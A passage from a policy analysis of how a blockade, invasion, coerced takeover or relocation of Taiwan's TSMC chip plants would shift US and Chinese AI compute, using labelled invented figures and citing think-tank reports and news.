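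The invented figures show why Taiwan became more valuable. A month's production of 6 is 6% of a stock of 100, but 15% of the 40 that remains if strikes destroy 60% of the stock. After nine months, a side that received all of Taiwan's output would have gone from 40 to 94, while a side without it would still have 40. A new kind of AI that needed a different type of processor could have a similar effect without strikes, because the old stock would lose much of its value.

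This weakens the argument that nobody would fight over Taiwan's chips when AGI is only months away, which holds only while data centres are safe. But a large share of the world's AI data centres are in the United States, and a missile strike on American soil would risk nuclear war. A government prepared to launch one would probably not base its next move on chip supply.

### How long recovery would take

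TSMC could restart after a blockade if its fabs were undamaged and its engineers still at work. If the fabs were lost, other countries would have to replace them. Martin and colleagues estimate that the United States and its allies would need two to five years to build enough capacity, on optimistic assumptions about tools, permits and workers. Many of their players had not understood this and suggested stockpiling or recycling chips.

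The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites two estimates that are much further apart. In one, other firms catch up with TSMC in 20 months. In the other, world production of microprocessors falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A rival could match TSMC's best process in 20 months and still be years from matching its volume, which AI companies would need. The 15-year figure describes something closer to a collapse of the whole industry. For a war that destroyed Taiwan's fabs but spared the toolmakers in Europe, Japan and the United States, RAND's range seems the most useful of the three, probably towards its upper end given the five to seven years that TSMC's chairman gave for a new generation of chips.

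Two years without Taiwan would be much more serious for AI than nine months. If the stock again started at 40 million and 5% of production continued, it would end up about 80% below the recent trend, or 62% below a path on which monthly additions stayed flat. No company could make up for that for long by renting from others. The two-year turns of Intelligence Rising therefore represent the loss of the fabs reasonably well, but a short blockade poorly. Losing the fabs should greatly reduce the research American companies can do, even if it doesn't stop them.

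### Whether the United States or China loses more

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. China's largest projects are much smaller than American ones. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But American companies buy most of Taiwan's chip output, so they have more to lose if a blockade stops it.

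Another invented example shows both effects. Suppose the world has 100 units of advanced chips, of which the United States has 75 and China has 10. Each month, the United States receives 4.8 units from Taiwan and makes 0.1 itself, while China receives 0.3 from Taiwan and makes 0.3 itself. China's even split between Taiwanese supply and domestic production is close to the one in *AI 2027*.

| | United States | China | American advantage |
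|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 75.0 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 1 |
| Nine months, no blockade | 119.1 | 15.4 | 7.7 to 1 |
| Nine months, blockade | 75.9 | 12.7 | 6.0 to 1 |
| Three years, no blockade | 251.4 | 31.6 | 8.0 to 1 |
| Three years, Taiwan's output lost | 78.6 | 20.8 | 3.8 to 1 |

The United States loses more on any measure of compute. After nine months it is 36% below its normal path, and China is 18% below. The United States is still far ahead at that point and remains ahead after three years. China catches up only if its own industry grows quickly. If its output tripled to 0.9 a month at the start, the American advantage after three years would be 1.9 to 1. If American fabs also produced 1 a month, the advantage would be 2.6 to 1.

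The Taiwan timelines essay also leaves open who would come out ahead, and suggests it depends on how fast each country can expand production at home. Washington would almost certainly end chip sales to China and crack down on smuggling. It would still have Intel and TSMC's Arizona plant, though Arizona lacks advanced packaging. Chinese fabs would keep working unless the United States bombed or sabotaged them. If each side disabled the other's fabs, the larger American stock of chips would again become the main advantage.

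A blockade could also cause a worldwide slump. Martin and colleagues suggest that the result may depend less on how fast China could build new fabs than on how long it could endure the slump, since foreigners with less money would buy fewer Chinese goods. They think an authoritarian government could probably build infrastructure faster, but they had not analysed how soon China could copy Western chipmaking tools. A deep recession would hurt American AI as well, because companies could no longer spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres.

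If AGI is a few months away, a blockade would help China little, because the leading American project already has most of its chips and can take more from other users. The blockade could still delay the project if the last step needed a much larger data centre whose chips had not yet left Taiwan, but Beijing would have to know that in advance. If AGI is two to five years away, a blockade would do the most damage to the American lead, because the lost supply of new chips would exceed the existing stock and most new fabs elsewhere would be unfinished. Over ten years or more, both countries could rebuild, and whichever rebuilt faster would have the advantage.

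Beijing would gain most from a blockade years before AGI, when it would have the least evidence that AGI was coming and would still need Taiwan's chips to build up its own stock. If it waited until the evidence was clear, a blockade would slow the United States less, because American data centres would already be full of chips.

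## Whether Taiwan's chip plants could be captured or denied to an attacker

A blockade would leave the fabs under Taiwanese control. If China conquered the island, it might get the plants running for itself, or they might stand idle. China might also force Taiwan, without invading, to keep running them on Beijing's terms. Exercises tend to treat these outcomes as a single move, "China takes TSMC". In recent games of Intelligence Rising, China gained chips from an invasion only when it restarted production.

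### What an occupier would need

An occupier would need TSMC's engineers to restart the fabs. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre on how Taiwan might respond to an invasion, stress that much of the engineers' knowledge is tacit, meaning it is hard to write down or teach. They think the lithography machines might not run properly for even a day without skilled staff.

The plants also depend on foreign suppliers. *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023), an analysis for Rice University's Baker Institute, points out that TSMC's customers design chips with American or British software, and that TSMC makes them on Dutch machines with chemicals from a handful of mostly Japanese firms. American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make other essential machines. An occupier would also need chip designs. Most of TSMC's AI chip designs belong to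 American customers, who would presumably stop sending them, so China would have to adapt its own designs to unfamiliar production lines.

Taiwanese officials and executives have long said that a captured TSMC would be useless. Gizmodo reported that Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators in October 2022 that if China got hold of the golden hen, "it won't be able to lay golden eggs". TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, had told CNN a few months earlier, "Nobody can control TSMC by force." Both men wanted Beijing to believe it would gain nothing from an invasion, but American analysts with less at stake largely agree with them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* concludes that China could not maintain the captured equipment without American machinery, let alone keep up with competitors.

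None of these specialists gives a probability, but most seem to think leading-edge production would be very unlikely to last under occupation. Older processes might last longer, because Chinese firms already make fairly advanced chips on older ASML machines. They could perhaps run Taiwan's less advanced lines for a while, which would give China more chips of a kind it can already make.

This forecast assumes that suppliers would refuse to serve the captured fabs. Yadav and Reason doubt that countries would keep up broad sanctions on China, since Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Thailand did not join the sanctions on Russia, a much easier target. An embargo on captured fabs would be easier to sustain because only a few companies in a few countries would have to take part. Chip buyers would also lose little, since the fabs would probably have stopped already.

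### Four ways to keep the fabs from an invader

Yadav and Reason assess four strategies that Taiwan might use.

| Strategy | Verdict | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten to destroy the fabs, and do so if China invades | Not very credible | Beijing wants Taiwan for political reasons, and Taiwan would ruin its own economy |
| Disable key equipment | A last resort, but more credible than demolition | Taiwan could avoid permanent destruction |
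| Evacuate key staff | Unlikely | Taiwan would have to identify the right people, get them out in time and persuade them to return |
| Protect the fabs indirectly, through sanctions, international law and foreign support for the island | Sanctions are probable but hard to sustain, and law is unlikely to stop China | The costs would fall on everyone, and powerful states have often ignored the law |

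The difficulty with disabling equipment is timing. If Taiwan acts early and then repels the invasion, it has damaged its main industry for nothing, but if it waits, Chinese troops may reach the plants first. Yadav and Reason add that the engineers inside the plants might make the decision themselves, whatever the government wanted. They also cite Chen's golden hen remark as a sign that Taiwan prefers sabotage, but they seem to have misread it. According to Tom's Hardware, Chen was telling legislators that TSMC could not produce high-end chips without foreign equipment and components, which is a reason not to sabotage the fabs.

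Yadav and Reason put TSMC's staff at about 73,000, and an evacuation would have to focus on a small part of it. They suggest Japan or South Korea as destinations. Taiwan would have to hold out long enough to move people, and it would lose chip production and the income from it while paying for a war. If engineers from Chinese firms could do the same jobs, the evacuation would achieve little. The Taiwanese government has shown no enthusiasm for the idea. In October 2022, after Bloomberg reported that American officials were considering an evacuation in the worst case, Defence Minister Chiu Kuo-cheng said that none of Taiwan's war games had included one, according to the Taipei Times. Chen told the same session that TSMC was a whole system that nobody could simply relocate.

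Another reported option is to remotely shut down the plants' extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest chip features. ASML, which makes the machines, had assured Dutch officials it could do this, according to a May 2024 Bloomberg story carried by TechCentral. The Dutch government had also run simulations of an invasion, the story said. It relied on anonymous sources, and ASML and TSMC declined to comment. The Tom's Hardware headline *TSMC's EUV machines are equipped with a remote self-destruct* is misleading, because Bloomberg's sources described only a shutoff.

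The shutoff may matter less than it appears to, because a captured fab would probably lose the use of its EUV machines anyway. The same sources said the machines soon stop working without ASML's spare parts. A remote command would disable them faster, and nobody on the island would have to carry it out under fire. But Bloomberg did not report who would give the order, or whether Taiwan's government would have a say.

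### The "Broken Nest" proposal

The best-known case for threatening to destroy the fabs is *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal. McKinney and Harris argue that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened, so an American threat to fight is dangerous and less and less credible. They want China to expect that even a militarily successful conquest would ruin its other goals, such as economic growth and stability at home.

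McKinney and Harris propose that Washington and Taipei plan a "targeted scorched-earth strategy" against TSMC's facilities. TSMC was China's most important chip supplier in 2021, and China made only 6% of the chips it used in 2020. Destroying the plants would therefore cripple Chinese high-tech industry during a war. The proposal is modeled on Sweden's threat during the Second World War to destroy the iron mines that Nazi Germany wanted.

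Beijing would have to believe that Taiwan would destroy its own chip plants. McKinney and Harris suggest a mechanism that would destroy them automatically once an invasion was confirmed, along with public plans to give TSMC's engineers refuge abroad. Taiwan could also announce that it would fire missiles at chip plants in mainland China, and the United States could prepare sanctions and hint that Japan, South Korea and Australia might build nuclear weapons. McKinney and Harris concede that none of these threats would be enough alone. They also want Washington to reassure Beijing that it won't support Taiwanese independence, so that China finds peace more tolerable.

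In a 2022 paper for Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, Harris wrote that a deterrent depends on how severe the threat is and how likely it is to be carried out. Losing TSMC would be severe, and the automatic mechanism is meant to make it likely that the threat would be carried out. But the mechanism would also take the decision away from Taiwan's leaders when they might most want to reconsider. It would respond only to an invasion, so it would do nothing about a blockade.

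Critics in the United States dispute the premise that chips influence Beijing's decision. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that China would want Taiwan just as much if the island were poor and agrarian, so destroying the fabs would not deter it. It also considers destruction unnecessary because the United States could stop the fabs by withholding machines and support. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects that deterrence normally works by threatening the enemy's assets, while destroying the fabs would threaten Taiwan's own. Taiwan's armed forces would need chips for their missiles, and destroying TSMC would not stop an invasion already under way.

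Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, defended destroying the fabs by comparing it to Britain's sinking of the French fleet in 1940, after France surrendered to Germany. Britain attacked because it feared Germany was about to acquire the ships, when it was already too late to deter an invasion of France. The comparison therefore supports denying the fabs to China once Taiwan has fallen, but it gives little support to the claim that threatening to destroy them would prevent a war.

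### When denial deters

A threat to destroy the chip plants deters an attacker who wants to use them, but it may encourage one who mainly wants its rival to lose them. The National Interest writes that China "would very much appreciate the destruction of TSMC", and Tom's Hardware similarly writes that depriving the United States of chips could be enough motive for an attack even if capturing the plants were futile.

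A small calculation shows when the threat backfires. Let F be the value to China of running the fabs, and keep D (the value of denying chips to the United States) and p (China's chance of winning) from the earlier inequality. Suppose that a Chinese victory would deliver working fabs, whose output China would keep from the United States, and that a defeat would leave them working in Taiwanese hands. The expected gain from the fabs is then

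p(F + D)

If an automatic mechanism destroys the fabs as soon as an invasion begins, China gets D whether it wins or loses. If someone disables them only after China has captured them, China gets D only when it wins, so its expected gain is pD, where p is its probability of winning. The table uses invented values and a p of one half.

| What China mainly wants | F | D | Expected gain, no denial plan | Fabs destroyed when the invasion begins | Fabs disabled only after capture |
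|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To run the fabs | 40 | 5 | 22.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| The United States to lose them | 5 | 40 | 22.5 | 40 | 20 |

Automatic destruction removes most of the reason to attack in the top row and nearly doubles that reason in the bottom row. In general, it deters only if F/D is greater than (1 − p)/p. At even odds, it deters only if China values running the fabs more than it values the American loss. If China has only a one in four chance of winning, it must value running the fabs more than three times as much as the American loss. Automatic destruction is therefore most likely to backfire against an attacker that expects to lose, because even a failed landing would cut off American chips.

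Disabling the fabs only after capture lowers the expected gain in both rows. This supports Yadav and Reason's view that disabling equipment should be a last resort. It is also a good reason to have a shutoff that someone can operate from abroad, since Taiwan could then wait until capture to disable the fabs. The calculation does not include the temporary loss of production that fighting would cause under any plan.

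The calculation probably makes the threat of destruction look more effective than it is, because it assumes that China could run the fabs after winning. If most specialists are right that it couldn't, F is close to zero and destroying the fabs would do little to reduce what China gains by winning. Deterrence would then depend on the damage to China's own chip supply, the punishment that McKinney and Harris emphasise. Destruction would make that damage last longer than a war alone would. In the bottom row, the extra damage would have to exceed 17.5 to outweigh what China gains from certain destruction. It might, because Chinese phone and car makers still need foreign chips, though export controls have reduced what China's AI companies would lose.

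Some analysts think Beijing would accept the damage. Collins and Erickson (2024), in *Annexation of Taiwan*, suggest that Chinese leaders might expect China's economy to endure a chip shortage better than its competitors' would. If Taiwan's fabs stayed idle, the world would have to rely on older chips, and China is on course to become the largest maker of those.

A race to AGI makes this reversal more likely. Restarting captured fabs could take years, if it worked at all, while American companies would start to run short of chips within months. A Chinese team that expects the race to end within five years therefore has good reason to value the American loss more than the fabs. If the American team announces that it will destroy TSMC's fabs if China invades, it may be promising what the Chinese team wants. The announcement would be more useful in a slower race, in which China had time to learn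 to run the fabs. Neither the announcement nor a late blockade would matter much in a race that will end within months.

Facilitators could have the Chinese team write down, before any threat, whether it would rather run the fabs or see them stop. A facilitator who assumes that every attacker wants TSMC intact will treat an American threat to the fabs as a deterrent, even in games where it should have made an attack more attractive.

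### How an ally's plan looks from Taipei

Disabling the fabs would also hurt Taiwan more than the United States. Once China controlled Taiwan, the United States would give up little by disabling them, because it would already have lost their chips. Taiwan would lose the centre of its economy and any hope of rebuilding quickly if it were later liberated.

At a conference in California in May 2023, the American congressman Seth Moulton mentioned the idea of telling China that "if you invade Taiwan, we're gonna blow up TSMC". Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official on the same panel, called it a terrible idea that would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. Moulton replied that he was not promoting the idea, but that American policymakers were actively debating such things. A Chinese television programme then posted a clip of his remark on the video app Douyin. The Taipei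 Times (2023) reports that Moulton accused the Chinese Communist Party of taking him out of context, and that Taiwan's foreign minister, Joseph Wu, called the coverage a product of Chinese "cognitive warfare".

But the Taiwanese government also rejected the idea itself. Chiu, the defence minister, said the armed forces were there to protect Taiwan's people and strategic resources and would not tolerate anyone bombing its facilities, according to Taiwan News. Hioe (2023) noted in the Taiwanese online magazine New Bloom that an American attack on TSMC would be an act of war, which Taiwan would resist by force. He criticised American proposals of this kind for ignoring that Taiwan would have a say. An exercise without a Taiwanese team has no player whose role is to raise these objections.

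Yadav and Reason point out that Taipei could take American advice to destroy the fabs as a sign that the United States did not intend to fight. The fear would have some basis, because without the fabs, the United States would have one less reason to defend Taiwan. An automatic mechanism would remove that reason just as the president was deciding whether to send forces. By making American intervention less likely, it could lower W, the cost of war to China in the earlier inequality.

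Beijing has used these suspicions. In early 2023, Chinese state media began discussing an alleged American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan", and China's foreign minister repeated the phrase in March. The Council on Foreign Relations worries that such talk weakens the Taiwanese public's will to resist. A shutoff controlled from abroad would be less shocking than a bombing plan, but Taipei would still have to trust its allies not to use it too soon, for example if Taiwan seemed about to give in to a blockade.

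### Taking over TSMC without an invasion

China might try to avoid all these forms of denial by taking control of TSMC while it was still working. In *Silicon Hegemon*, Gabriel Collins, an energy and security analyst at the Baker Institute, and Andrew Erickson of the US Naval War College imagine how this could happen. In May 2027, China begins live-fire exercises around Taiwan and orders ships and aircraft to stop for inspection on its side of the strait. Xi Jinping personally assures TSMC's suppliers and customers that their shipments and the fuel for the fabs' power stations are safe. Other trade dries up because insurers warn shipping companies away. The White House refuses to send forces through the exercise zones.

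By August, TSMC's market value has fallen from $700 billion to $300 billion. Chinese state-backed buyers then offer to buy a controlling 51% stake, which would cost about $153 billion at that valuation, compared with $357 billion before the crisis. China will protect traffic to the island if TSMC and Taipei accept, but the exercises may go on for months if they refuse.

Collins and Erickson call this a "low-probability, high-impact contingency" and say it could well fail. They still think it might tempt Beijing, which could raise or lower the pressure at will and leave Washington to decide whether to fire first. The chip plants' engineers would still be at work and the machines undamaged.

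The suppliers would also be in a very different position than after an invasion. Cutting off a working TSMC because its owner had changed would deprive Apple, Nvidia and much of the world's industry of chips they could otherwise still buy, whereas cutting off an occupied, idle fab would do its former customers almost no further harm. In their 2024 paper, Collins and Erickson compare such an embargo to an economic "murder-suicide pact" and doubt that American allies, or powerful interests within the United States, would agree to it. The industry players in RAND's exercise wanted to keep buying from fabs under Chinese control, which offers some support for this view.

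China could then decide who got the chips. Collins and Erickson expect it to reserve the best ones for companies such as Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, or to demand technology in return for supplies. China might also stop TSMC from investing in Arizona. The invented figures from the section on blockades illustrate what this could mean for AI. They start with 75 units of compute in the United States and 10 in China.

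| After nine months | United States | China | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade, no chips leave Taiwan | 75.9 | 12.7 | 6.0 to 1 |
| China takes half of the American supply | 97.5 | 37.0 | 2.6 to 1 |
| China takes all of the American supply | 75.9 | 58.6 | 1.3 to 1 |

These figures are upper limits on China's gain, since Nvidia could withhold its designs and South Korean firms could withhold their memory chips. Even so, a coerced takeover could help China's AI industry far more than a blockade or a captured, idle fab. It would be the best outcome for a Chinese team that wanted chips for itself. It would also be hard to reverse, because American companies would depend on China's goodwill for each new shipment.

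Buying a controlling stake in TSMC would be difficult. American investors hold 41% of the TSMC shares traded in Taiwan. If they all refused to sell, a buyer would need about 86% of the rest to reach 51%. Collins and Erickson suggest that Taiwan's government take a golden share, a special stake with a veto over any takeover, like the one the British government has in Rolls-Royce. American courts and regulators could also freeze or cancel sales made under military pressure. In 2015, Tsinghua Unigroup, a Chinese state-backed company, tried to buy stakes in three Taiwanese chip packaging and testing firms, and a Taiwanese security review helped end all three deals.

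But these legal defences work only while Taipei is willing to use them. A government that had given in to a quarantine could waive its golden share immediately. China would want the purchase mainly because it would look like an ordinary business deal, which would give foreign suppliers an excuse to keep supplying TSMC. A military and economic response that kept Taipei from giving in would therefore protect TSMC better than any change to its share structure.

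Collins and Erickson's scenario depends heavily on the behavior of TSMC's staff, who might be harder to control than its shares. TSMC needs its people to work very precisely and put in extra effort, and Collins and Erickson think even a little "quiet quitting" could devastate its output. Many of its executives are American citizens or have children who are. But workers who had avoided a war, kept their jobs and still had families on the island might well keep working, especially if the new owner changed little at first.

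## Whether moving chip production abroad lowers the risk of war

China would gain less from stopping, capturing or buying TSMC's plants in Taiwan if the United States got more of its chips elsewhere. This is the main argument for relocation, which means building advanced chip plants outside Taiwan or moving existing production abroad. Critics fear that relocation would give Americans less reason to defend the island, or would push Beijing to attack before the new plants open.

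In an exercise, an American team might subsidise new plants, threaten tariffs unless TSMC builds them, or try to fly engineers and machines out of Taiwan after a crisis begins. Real American governments have used subsidies and tariff threats, but nobody has attempted an emergency transfer.

### What TSMC is building in the United States

TSMC announced in 2020 that it would build in Arizona. Its first fab there makes 4nm chips and now contributes to the company's profits, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. Workers were installing machines in the second fab in October 2026, and it should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than TSMC had planned, according to UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*. Chen reports that TSMC will start installing machines in the third fab in September 2027 and that the site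 for the fourth is being prepared. If the third fab moves from installation to production as fast as the second, it will start production around the middle of 2028.

TSMC has also applied for a tax break on a $22.6 billion plant near College Station, Texas, though the application does not commit it to build the plant. Construction could start in 2027, but the plant would not make chips commercially until 2031, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*.

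These plans would leave the United States heavily dependent on Taiwan. TSMC has nearly 20 plants in development, 13 of them in Taiwan and five or six abroad, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). If the plants were all the same size, which they aren't, Taiwan would get about 70% of the new capacity. It already has a larger share than that of existing capacity, so it would still have more than 70% of the total once they all opened. The Stimson Center also doubts that American production will keep pace with American demand.

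### What Washington and Taipei agreed

In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan agreed that Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production. Taiwan also promised at least $250 billion in credit guarantees, which protect lenders if a borrower can't repay. The US Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment* lists these terms, along with a tariff exemption for companies that build in the United States. Washington is considering a broad tariff on imported chips under Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. While building an American plant, a Taiwanese company could import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying this tariff. Once the plant was complete, the limit would fall to 1.5 times its capacity.

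Suppose TSMC planned an American plant for 100,000 wafers a year. It could import the equivalent of 250,000 wafers duty-free during construction and 150,000 afterwards. Once the plant opened, its own output would bring the tariff-free supply back to 250,000 wafers. If TSMC sold exactly that many to American customers, 60% would still be imports. The terms reward companies for relocating some production but don't push them close to independence from Taiwan. UDN's *談美232關稅 鄭麗君：非半導體優惠已落實 半導體預先取得配額內免稅* reports that Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said in November that chips above the quota would face a tariff of at most 15%.

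The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US* reports that Washington had still not announced the broad tariff as of 26 November. Since 15 January, Washington has charged 25% on a narrow group of advanced chips, with exceptions for certain uses, according to the accounting firm EY (2026). American data centres are exempt. A review that could end their exemption was due on 1 July but had not appeared by late August, according to Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. American AI companies could still fill their data centres with Taiwanese chips at that point without paying the tariff. For AI chips, the threat of future tariffs has put more pressure on TSMC than actual tariffs have put on its customers.

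Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, has asked for much more than the agreement contains. In January he said he wanted to bring 40% of Taiwan's entire chip supply chain and production to the United States, and that if this didn't happen, tariffs would probably rise to 100%, according to Cyprus Mail's *Taiwan tells US it is 'impossible' to move 40 per cent* (2026). He had proposed a "50-50" split a few months earlier. Cheng, who led Taiwan's negotiators, said she had told the Americans that moving 40% or 50% was impossible. Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan says impossible to move 40 percent chip capacity to US* reports that she compared the industry to an iceberg with its foundation under water.

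Lutnick's targets are hard to compare because officials and journalists describe them differently. Quartz's *Trump wants Taiwan to move half of its U.S. chip supply* describes the goal as meeting half of American demand at home. That would require fewer plants than moving half of Taiwan's production, because Taiwan also supplies other countries.

### Keeping the newest process in Taiwan

The Taiwanese government has repeatedly changed its limits on how advanced TSMC's foreign plants may be. It used to require them to stay at least two generations behind the company's newest process. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese govt clears TSMC to make 2nm chips abroad* reports that economics minister J.W. Kuo dismissed those limits as "old-time rules" and said companies should decide for themselves. But in March 2025 another minister confirmed that an "N-1" rule would apply to TSMC's latest American investment,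 according to TVBS News' *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC's U.S. investment* (2025). That rule requires plants abroad to stay at least one generation behind the newest process.

Taiwan's legislature later strengthened the rule's legal basis. Article 22 of the amended law lets officials set conditions on foreign investments, and the premier confirmed that it was essentially about TSMC, according to heise online's *Now official*. Officials can also reject or cancel an investment that compromises national security or damages the economy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*. Lin Fa-cheng, a deputy science minister, has since described a stricter rule, N-2, which would keep foreign plants two generations behind. Its legal status is unclear, and Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* describes it as under consideration.

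The N-1 rule probably restricts the United States little, because foreign plants take so long to build that they fall behind anyway. When Arizona starts making 3nm chips in 2027, Taiwan will have been making 2nm chips for almost two years. If a Texas plant opened in 2031, it would open about three years after TSMC expects to start making its next generation, A14. An N-2 rule could be a real obstacle, because the second Arizona fab would break it unless Taiwan counted A16, an improved 2nm process due in 2027, as a new generation.

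Americans could still build powerful AI with chips one generation behind. TSMC expects A14 chips to use 25% to 30% less power than 2nm chips at the same speed, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). That saving is useful to a data centre, but forgoing it would do much less harm than losing most of the chip supply. The rule protects Taiwan's technical lead, but Taiwan's importance in an AI crisis depends mainly on how many chips it makes.

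Domino Theory cited polling in which many people worried that moving chipmaking to America weakens the silicon shield. The rule also addresses that worry, and Cheng has promised that Taiwan's science parks will stay where they are and that chip capacity on the island will far exceed Taiwanese investment abroad.

### Less to gain from an attack

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call for the United States to make AI chips at home because its supply depends heavily on Taiwan. In *The Chip Insider®–One-China*, an analysis for the research firm TechInsights, Hutcheson (2026) writes that China's opportunity to deny the United States access to TSMC "diminishes daily" as chip production in Arizona improves.

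The table uses the invented figures from the section on blockades to show how much difference American plants could make after three years. China again gets half of its new chips from Taiwan.

| Situation | United States | China | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 251.4 | 31.6 | 8.0 to 1 |
| Taiwan lost, American plants make 2% of US supply | 78.6 | 20.8 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Taiwan lost, American plants make 25% | 119.1 | 20.8 | 5.7 to 1 |
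| Taiwan lost, American plants make 50% | 163.2 | 20.8 | 7.8 to 1 |

If American plants made half the country's supply, an attack would still leave the United States with about a third less compute than it would otherwise have had, but the balance would barely change because China would also lose half of its new chips. This protection would weaken if China could make the same number of chips entirely at home, and the American advantage in the last row would fall to 5.2 to 1.

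The American agreements with Taiwan may reduce both what China could gain by attacking Taiwan, through their investment terms, and what it would lose, through export controls. Kung Ming-hsin, Taiwan's economics minister, said in October that Taiwan would make it a crime to ship restricted AI hardware to China, partly because of commitments in its trade agreement with Washington, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. If this worked, China would have less to lose from a war.

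Relocation might also redirect a Chinese attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rival states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project close to achieving dominance in AI. If American chips came from Arizona, a Chinese government determined to stop an American project would have less reason to blockade Taiwan and more reason to hack or strike targets in the United States. That would be better for Taiwan, but a missile strike on Arizona would be more likely than a quarantine of Taiwan to start a nuclear war.

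### Whether the United States would still defend Taiwan

Ars Technica's *Taiwan rejects Trump's demand to shift 50% of chip manufacturing into US* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Lutnick suggested Taiwan could move half its chip supply chain to the United States in exchange for "some kind of security guarantee". Taiwan would give up America's interest in protecting its chip supply in exchange for a promise. Breaking that promise would damage a president's credibility, but abandoning Taiwan while it is the source of most American AI chips would also cut off those chips. Taiwan therefore has reason to doubt that the exchange would make it safer.

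The earlier inequality gives a rough idea of how far American support would have to fall to cancel the benefit of relocation. With export controls and an intense AI race, P + D was 30 + 45 and W + S was 60 + 10, so attacking was slightly better than not attacking. If D, the value of denying chips to the United States, shrinks in proportion to Taiwan's share of American supply, a fall in that share from 90% to 50% reduces D to 25. P + D is then 55, while W + S is still 70. Attacking would become the better choice again only if W fell below 45.

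That would cut the total cost of war to China, W, by more than a quarter. Taiwanese resistance and most of the damage to Chinese trade would remain. If the expected American response made up half of W, it would have to shrink by more than half to produce that cut. This seems unlikely if President Lai is right that American support for Taiwan has older and broader sources than chips. On these numbers, the loss of American interest is a real drawback of relocation but probably smaller than the benefit.

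The risk of war could be higher during the transition than the totals indicate. Once new fabs are under construction, American politicians can start talking as if Taiwan no longer matters, years before those fabs replace much of its output. If Beijing believed them, W would fall before D, and an attack could look more attractive until D fell too.

### The closing window

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick worry about the same years for a different reason. If cutting off Taiwan's chips will hurt the United States less in the future, a government that wants to cut them off has an incentive to do it soon. Suppose Taiwan's share of American supply falls by eight percentage points a year, from 90% now to 50% in five years. D then falls by 4 a year, from 45 to 25, while P stays at 30 and S at 10.

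The last three columns of the table give China's net gain from an attack, (P + D) − (W + S). In one column, W stays at 60. In the other two, China's growing forces reduce W by 6 a year for two years, then W stays at 48.

| Year | Taiwan's share | D | Relocation, W stays at 60 | Relocation, W falls to 48 | No relocation, W falls to 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 45 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| 1 | 82% | 41 | +1 | +7 | +11 |
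| 2 | 74% | 37 | −3 | +9 | +17 |
| 3 | 66% | 33 | −7 | +5 | +17 |
| 4 | 58% | 29 | −11 | +1 | +17 |
| 5 | 50% | 25 | −15 | −3 | +17 |

If W stays at 60, China loses 4 for each year it waits, and the danger is greatest at the start. If its forces are improving, it gains 6 a year from their progress and loses 4 to relocation, so it does better to wait until year 2. After that it gains nothing by waiting, and a delay until year 5 would lose it 12 and turn its net gain from war into a net loss. The danger is therefore greatest when China's forces are almost ready and the American plants are not.

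In this example, relocation doesn't make an attack more profitable in any year. Without it, China's net gain from attacking would rise to 17 and stay there. But China could then put off the decision for another decade without losing anything, hoping that Taiwan would agree to unification or that the Americans would lose interest. With relocation, China could no longer wait so freely. Critics of relocation have to believe that this deadline is more dangerous than a lasting incentive to attack.

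Suppose the chance of an attack without relocation is 3% a year, or about 26% over ten years, and relocation cuts it to 1% a year from the third year on. Relocation would then lower the ten-year risk unless the chance of an attack in each of the first two years rose above 10.6%, more than three times its old level. An increase that large is possible if Chinese leaders think AGI will decide the balance of power, but hard to believe if they care mainly about sovereignty, as most China specialists think, because relocation would not affect that motive.

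Beijing has shown little sign so far of feeling this pressure. TSMC has greatly expanded its Arizona plans, yet by late 2026 some American officials thought a Chinese invasion before 2028 had become less likely. Hutcheson, who sees Arizona's growth as a source of urgency, had predicted a conflict in 2027 but came to doubt that date because of purges in the Chinese military. At least for now, the condition of China's forces seems to matter more than American fabs.

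The window might also close more suddenly than the table suggests. Until Arizona has advanced packaging, new fabs could keep opening there for years without much reducing American dependence. One packaging plant could then make all their output usable at once. If packaging opened only in year 4 of the invented timeline, D would stay at 45 through year 3 and then drop to 29. China would lose 16 by waiting from year 3 to year 4, four times as much as under a steady decline.

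### Too slow for a crisis

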